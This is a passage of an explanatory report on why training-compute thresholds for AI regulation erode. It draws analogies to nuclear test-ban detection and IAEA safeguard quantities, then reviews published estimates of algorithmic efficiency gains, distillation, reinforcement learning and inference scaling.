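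These methods only partly replace testing. The Council judged that under a ban, countries could confidently deploy only designs within the range of those they had already tested. France planned a new warhead for its cruise missile, but based it on a deliberately "robust" concept that it had checked in its final tests in 1995. A long testing record therefore remains an advantage. The National Academies' *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing*, a chapter of their 2002 report, counted more than 1,000 American tests and 45 Chinese ones. Computing power had become a much smaller obstacle by then. A personal computer in 2000 could perform a billion operations per second, a hundred times as many as the mainframes American scientists had used to design much of the stockpile.

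A country might also test in secret. The 2002 report concluded that nobody could confidently hide an explosion above 1 or 2 kilotons. Below that level, hidden tests would help experienced countries more than beginners. Russia could develop small battlefield weapons and do part of the work on the first stage of a larger one, but it could not complete a new strategic warhead. Such progress would add little to the threat its existing arsenal already posed to the United States. The report reached a similar conclusion about China. India and Pakistan had more to learn from testing, but they could not develop thermonuclear weapons with only tests small enough to hide.

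In 2012 the National Research Council largely kept to these judgements. It thought hydronuclear tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities. It also noted that the risk of discovery grows quickly with repeated testing. A country with a 90% chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three, and developing a weapon usually takes several tests. A single test could still be useful, for example to confirm that engineers had fixed a fault.

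### The accusations of 2026

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret testing in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026. He said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He also repeated an earlier American assessment that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, but gave no dates or yields for them. The United States circulated the speech as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

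The organisation that monitors the test ban did not confirm the accusation against China. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued the same day, Floyd said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. It can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far below that level, so their cause could not be determined from the data.

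The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports further evidence from another American official, Christopher Yeaw. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. Yeaw thought it was almost certainly a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. The two locations that Floyd published are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such small events can be imprecise.

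A formula in the National Research Council's report gives an idea of the possible yield. For hard rock that transmits seismic waves well, it is:

magnitude = 4.45 + log10(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons for an explosion in close contact with the rock. According to Schneider, Yeaw said that decoupling might have reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, or even more. A factor of 20 to 40 would put the yield at 400 to 800 tons. The accusation is therefore physically plausible, but the calculation assumes that the event was a decoupled nuclear explosion, which is the point in dispute. Yeaw also said that the United States could not determine the yield from the seismic data.

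China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Donald Trump had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025. A Kremlin spokesman said neither Russia nor China had carried out nuclear tests, according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*. No other government had confirmed the American account by 17 February, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

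Schneider, who argues for American tests, believes that tests of a few hundred tons could help China deploy advanced high-yield warheads. He cites a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which found that a 500-ton limit would let designers study a critical step in how the first stage works. The National Academies accepted in 2002 that small tests could help with part of that work, but doubted that a country would rely on a new first stage without testing it at full strength. Schneider's case depends on how far Chinese designers would trust a partial result.

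The United States is still trying to improve its ability to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment meant to help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the method that China allegedly used.

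### A nuclear measure that depends on technique

The "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer nuclear counterpart to a compute threshold than a yield limit is. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their work around these amounts and aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for governments to respond.

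The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and von Hippel and colleagues report that later improvements greatly reduced the amount needed. The National Academies noted that better designs let a country make more weapons from the same stock. In 1995 Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the IAEA's figures for the material needed to make a bomb were several times too high. If they are right, a government could divert enough material for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors try to detect.

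The IAEA has kept its figures. It explains that they include material lost during processing and manufacture, and that they are not critical masses. A country under full safeguards may not divert any nuclear material to weapons, even in amounts below these figures. Including losses helps explain why the plutonium figure is higher than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, but it does not answer the objection that better designs need less.

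Lower figures would also be hard to enforce. At a plant that separates several tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error in the accounts amounts to tens of kilograms, so inspectors could not rely on measurements alone to detect the loss of one or two kilograms. Bombs need less material as technique improves, but the IAEA can lower its figure only as far as its inspectors can measure.

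## How does a smaller training run come to match a larger one?

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, much as bomb designers learned to get a nuclear explosion from less plutonium. They improve the model's design, choose better data and copy from stronger models. They also spend compute on work that isn't counted as part of the training run.

### A curve that moves left

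On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase in compute, models trained with one set of techniques lie along a rising line. A better technique moves the line to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the size of this shift the compute efficiency gain.

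If the gain is 4, a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as an older run of 10^25. A developer who still spends 10^25 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 with the old technique. Researchers call the larger number effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

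A fixed threshold limits training compute only, so the effective compute available below it rises with each improvement. Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year. Then:

compute needed after t years = C0 / g^t

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed that size.

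| Yearly gain (g) | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

These rates are illustrative. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60, all of them uncertain. At a rate of 3, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's 10^25 trigger in a little over two years, and at 60 it does so in about seven months.

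According to *The Closing Window*, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capability on the large computing clusters they monitor, and eventually even that stops helping because the training run also fits on a small cluster that nobody monitors. A run of 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, the smallest in the table, would take a single A100 chip about two and a half weeks at its rated speed.

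The formula also assumes that large and small runs gain equally from an improvement, which experiments on model design contradict.

### Architecture and training recipes

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Developers then switched to the transformer, which processes many tokens at once during training and underlies today's models. They have since changed many of its smaller components.

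*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute these changes saved by training small models with and without each one and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together overstated the combined effect nearly threefold.

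The switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed for training, and the reduction was greater for larger runs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Dividing compute better between model size and data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, because earlier practice had favoured large models trained on too little text.

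The figure of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues apply the result to runs more than 100,000 times larger. The general finding that some techniques help large runs more than small ones is better supported than any particular multiplier.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited much more from new algorithms than small ones. If they are right, a single efficiency gain cannot describe every developer's position. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that multiplying efficiency by training compute works only when the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, partly because a technique that helps only in large runs may look unpromising in a small test. A compute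 cap might therefore erode more slowly than the historical record suggests.

Claims about individual techniques also need checking. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and for years nearly every developer used one called AdamW. *Muon* (2025) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, reaches the same loss as AdamW with 48–52% of the FLOP. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, found smaller gains than their developers had claimed, and says that one influential comparison may have favoured Muon. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), found that Muon gave a speed-up of only about 10% on models with 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version gave 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training.

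### Better data

Developers can also get more from a training run by choosing its text carefully. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Later teams collected far more of the web and trained separate models to predict which pages would be useful.

Patel and Han (2026), in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data and better training recipes. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using both together gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

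These results may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from selective data because they have less capacity to absorb poor text. A large model may do better with a bigger, less filtered collection, since strict filtering leaves less text and forces the developer to repeat it. Their test also combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, and a test of programming or advanced mathematics might have favoured other data.

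Some developers use existing models to write new training text, known as synthetic data. Epoch AI gives the example of phi-4, a small Microsoft model that was trained partly on text produced with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o. Generating the text took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each example.

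DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training it took only 3% of the compute used for BERT. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Large developers now use distillation routinely. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with the help of a larger model called Behemoth.

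Distillation is mainly a way to catch up. If the best available teacher was trained with 10^25 FLOP, a student can approach its performance with much less compute. But training a student with another 10^25 FLOP will not by itself produce a model better than the teacher, as Epoch AI notes in qualifying its definition of effective compute. This offers regulators limited reassurance, because a dangerous capability is still dangerous when a second developer reaches it.

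### DeepSeek-R1 and its replications

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had introduced only months earlier. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 led on six.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reconstructs the compute. DeepSeek started from its earlier V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

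6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many answers to each question. Epoch AI assumes 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, averaging 4,000 tokens. Over 8,000 steps the model would have written about 2 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP for generation and training. A second phase of unknown size followed. If it used as much compute as the first, the total for R1 would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues estimate. The numbers of questions and answers come from earlier DeepSeek work, so the estimate for reinforcement learning could easily be off by a factor of two.

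Even so, the total is less than half the EU's 10^25 trigger, which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass, in 2023. Much of the efficiency came from V3. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored significantly lower, a difference Epoch AI attributes to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data. DeepSeek may also have benefited from distilling other companies' models. If so, counting only DeepSeek's own FLOP leaves out some of the compute R1 required.

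DeepSeek published R1's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. The company also described its method but held back the training data and many details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) documents how other groups soon filled the gaps.

Many of these groups collected difficult problems, had R1 write out solutions, discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned a smaller model on the rest. The Light-R1 project did this with about 76,000 solutions, then ran a second round with about 3,000 solutions to harder problems. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size had scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples. Another project, LIMO, scored 57.1% after training on only 817 examples.

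Fine-tuning on this scale takes very little compute. If Light-R1's 76,000 solutions averaged 8,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of R1's total. But the project started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already put through a full pre-training run. The figure covers only adding reasoning to an existing model, and a developer without a good open model to start from would need far more compute.

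Some of the scores may also be inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mentioned removing common test questions from their training data. Several of the open datasets contained material from MATH500, another mathematics test.

Other groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1, an attempt by the AI company Hugging Face to rebuild the whole training process in public, and TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley. Published methods also spread without anyone copying a model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of the Chinese models GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 adopted the Muon optimizer.

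### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The first phase of R1's reinforcement learning produced an intermediate model, R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI also compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

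The comparison with GPT-4o is weakened because OpenAI has not confirmed how it made o1, and because o1-high writes much longer answers, so some of the improvement comes from the extra computation used at inference. The gains also depend on a strong pre-trained model, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them.

A developer can replace some training compute by spending more compute on each answer, which is known as inference scaling. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that increasing training compute 10- to 100-fold cuts the inference compute needed by about a factor of 10. If the exchange also works in reverse, a model trained with 10 to 100 times less compute could compensate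 by using about ten times as much per answer, at least within some range.

The user then pays for that compute with every request. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post sceptical of most efficiency estimates, accepts the factor of 3 but explains it mainly by distillation.

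Yet the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write longer answers. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on one software-engineering test. Such costs limit everyday use, but they would not stop someone who needs only a few good answers to a dangerous question.

### What a count of one run leaves out

Epoch AI and writers from an AI policy newsletter at Google DeepMind make three objections to policies based on training compute. The first is that a compute total counts every FLOP equally, although reinforcement learning can add far more capability per FLOP than further pre-training. When they wrote, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every three to five months. If that continued for long, reinforcement learning would make up most of the total, and a model could stay below the threshold while becoming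 much more capable than the threshold was meant to allow.

Their second objection concerns compute spent outside the final run, which the usual rules don't count. Examples include training a teacher model and training reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some laws do count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

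The third objection is that users often work with more than a bare model. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model tools for reading files, running programs and correcting its own work. These tools make the model much better at programming without further training.

Epoch AI says that if more efficient pre-training were the only change, regulators could respond by periodically revising the threshold. The other techniques require different fixes, and some have no good fix.

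| Source of improvement | What the count for the final run misses | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training recipe | greater capability per FLOP | lower the threshold |
| Data filtering | greater capability per FLOP; selecting the text | lower the threshold |
| Synthetic data | generating the text, under some rules | count it |
| Distillation | training and running the teacher | add the teacher's compute |
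| Reinforcement learning | greater capability per FLOP; reward models | set a separate threshold |
| Inference scaling, tools | everything after training | none within a training count |

If regulators added the teacher model's compute to every student model's total, even a tiny model distilled from a very large one would cross the threshold, however little it could do. Regulators would also need to know which teacher a developer had used, which is hard to find out when the student learned from text posted online.

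Epoch AI still considers training compute useful for deciding which new models deserve attention, because the most capable models will probably continue to be those trained with the most compute. That argument offers less support for a cap, which has to prevent everyone who stays below it from reaching a given capability.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer can build a more capable model with the same budget.

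They include cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, and write a model's performance as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money invested, *f_h* converts it into operations, and *f_a* converts the operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

Suppose a small company has one-hundredth of the leading developer's compute, and efficiency improves tenfold a year for both. After two years the small company can match the leader's original model. By then efficiency gains alone have raised the leader's effective compute 100-fold. If the leader also increases its training compute fivefold a year, the recent trend for the largest models, its effective compute has grown 2,500-fold, and its lead over the small company has widened from 100-fold to 2,500-fold.

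*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 language models, found that greater training compute explained 80–90% of performance among the best models. But the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell about 50-fold among major developers between early 2023 and early 2025, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

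That second figure probably overstates the improvement in training methods. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from each model's own parameters and training tokens, so a distilled model looks extremely efficient because its teacher's compute is not counted. Some developers may also have tuned small models for this kind of test. Technical progress shared across developers accounted for a factor of only 7.5. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company's models could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so models with the same training compute may have very different capabilities even on the day a threshold takes effect.

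Pilz and colleagues conclude that most new dangerous capabilities should appear first in models from the largest developers, so oversight of a few companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar biological tools might help someone design a weapon.

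How long the large developers stay ahead depends partly on what they share. They now publish fewer technical details than they did in 2019, which slows the spread of new methods. Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, since anyone who downloads them can skip the training run. Anyone who steals unpublished weights can skip it too.

During that lead, governments could require companies to test their models and share the results, and developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Such defences will not work against every threat. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

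## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take about ten years to come within the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. At the highest rate, it would take less than 14 months.

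The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Some count only pre-training, while others include post-training and small models trained using larger ones. Some researchers also report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half. With a halving time of *h* months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, which is about 2.8× for eight months and 64× for two months.

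### Lines on a graph and joint models

Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of estimating the rate. In the simpler one, which it calls "lines on a graph", researchers choose a capability level and, among the models that have reached it, keep each one that took less compute than any before it. They then fit a line to the compute of those models over time, and the slope of the line is the rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown reported in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

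The rate depends heavily on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for a model to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed to reach 84% halved every 5.4 months. At 88%, close to the best performance at the time, the halving time was 0.67 months, which would mean a fall of more than 200,000-fold a year.

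A trend line fitted to very few models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold a year. Two companies developed the models separately, so the month between their releases is little evidence of how long the improvement took.

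The other approach is to fit one equation to all the AI models at once, relating capability to compute and release date. This uses more of the data and depends less on any single model, but the researchers have to assume the form of the equation. If compute and time don't affect capability in the way they assumed, the estimated rate will be wrong.

### The 2024 estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a joint model to language models released between 2012 and 2023 and measured performance by loss. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the 2024 paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months across 231 models (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7× reduction a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with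 updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

The study also estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a median factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The interval was wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they exclude reasoning models and most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The equation also treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study and wrote the Epoch AI post, now says this assumption is "clearly false".

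Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how that assumption could bias the result. In the 2024 model, the rate of progress is how much models improve per year with the amount of training data held fixed, divided by how much they improve as the data grow. If developers with weaker methods tended to compensate by using more data, extra data would seem to help less than it really does. The divisor would then be too small and the estimated rate of progress too high. If the developers with the best methods also used the most data, the estimate would be too low.

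Experiments that change only the amount of data avoid this problem. Whitfill used them to check the 2024 study, and his first-pass estimate was that it overstated progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the exponent, so taken at face value it would reduce 3× a year to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year. Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. But Whitfill and two colleagues also estimated the rate with a different statistical model, and their central figure was again 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

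### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss also depends on the test text and misses much of what post-training adds. Benchmarks measure more useful abilities, but most become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

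They then relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes made with one recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out those known to be distilled, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in compute is therefore:

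e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

This gives the headline figure of about 6× a year. The value of *k* rests on only twelve models, four from each of three families. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives 4× a year (95% interval 1–10×), and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20× (7–50×). Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

They also repeated the calculation using the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, and got 9× a year. The two groups overlap only partly, because a company can top the rankings with a mediocre method and an enormous amount of compute.

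### The least compute for each score

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also led the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap. He applied the lines-on-a-graph method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute figures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every five points on the index and fitted a line for each one.

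The median slope was 16× a year. A mean weighted toward the thresholds that Scher considered better supported was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Individual slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000×.

The steepest of these, at 45 points, starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. One critic argued that the whole result came from cases like this. In the critic's view, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were trained with a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could beat them using less compute without having discovered much. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted mean fell to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that these models didn't explain the result but still thought the spread of slopes showed the method to be unreliable.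 The median looks like the safer number, since a few extreme slopes have little effect on it.

Other objections also apply to the median. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Some of the index scores for older models are estimates. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by extra compute at inference.

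As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored better, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a fall in compute of about 40× a year. The newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers, but the two models scored about the same even before post-training.

After weighing this result against earlier work, Scher's best guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and he expected some model to match its score with a twentieth of that by 29 September 2026. His critic forecast about a thirteenth. Their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested, but the critic added that falling compute on this index would overstate real progress.

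### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how fast the best models would improve through better methods if compute did not grow. It is harder to measure because nobody has trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and 2023 methods to see how it would perform.

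Catch-up can be faster because a follower can distil the leader's model and knows from the start that the capability is attainable. The 6× figure from Ho and colleagues excludes known distilled models and the 16–60× figure includes them, which probably explains part of the gap. Mertens and colleagues report a 50-fold fall over two years among major developers, or about 7× a year, which lies between the two.

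Regulators worried about a capability that today's largest models already have should look at the catch-up rate, which shows how soon smaller developers will have it too. The frontier rate matters more for capabilities that no model has reached yet.

### Epoch AI's best guess

In early 2026 Ho judged that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 10× a year, counting all training, including post-training. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×. The intervals in the studies he reviewed range from 1.1× to 300× a year, but results from different methods and data sets are all consistent with rates of several times a year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence.

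His figure is higher than the older 3× partly because of post-training. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU gives only 2–5× a year.

Ho also sees a problem with his own number. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they account for all of it.

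*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a much lower rate. Its author, who says he has no experience of training language models, estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and the correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He divides this drop, largely by guesswork, into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, and together they come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

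### Newer figures

Much of the work published in 2026 reuses the older estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× a year for modern models but uses 3× to be cautious. The range of 3× to 60× in *The Closing Window* comes from the 2024 study, Epoch AI's post and Scher's analysis, so it doesn't independently support any of them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the yearly fall in inference costs from better algorithms as 3.22× (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×) and treats this as agreement with the rate for pre-training. But if distillation explains most of that fall, two different processes may have similar rates by coincidence.

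In experiments published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in September 2026, Patel and Han found that better model recipes and better data together gave a 15-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP, or 1.57× a year. Better recipes alone gave 1.24× a year, and better data alone gave 1.51× a year. They expect their combined rate to be too low for the largest models, because some techniques only help in bigger runs or with longer texts. They also left out synthetic data, text written by paid experts, and improvements in how models split text into tokens.

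Experiments like these avoid Whitfill's selection problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Their weakness is that they are small. A run of 10^19 FLOP is a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's cap.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also worked from small experiments, but they extrapolated the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs to large runs. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of their results, in which the advantage grew from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

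Those two figures are enough to show how the extrapolation works. If the loss of each architecture falls as a power of compute, the advantage also grows as a power of compute:

gain = c × compute^p

Compute rose 30-fold between the two points and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so *p* is log(4.1) / log(30), or about 0.42. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.6. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of roughly 14,000×. Epoch AI puts the total at more than 20,000×, which works out to 2.23× a year.

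The extrapolation is very sensitive to *p*. With 0.35 instead of 0.42, the advantage at 10^23 FLOP would be only about 5,000×. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their figures and now find a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2.1× a year. They attribute 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the better division of compute between model size and data, both of which help large runs more. At 10^16 FLOP the whole gain might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

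If they are right, part of what earlier studies measured as progress was growth in compute. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then improved nothing else. The transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing as developers trained larger models, and fitting a joint model like the one from 2024 would have shown new progress every year.

The rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues assume, for example, that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale. As developers train these models with more and more compute, their efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but doesn't change compared with an ordinary transformer.

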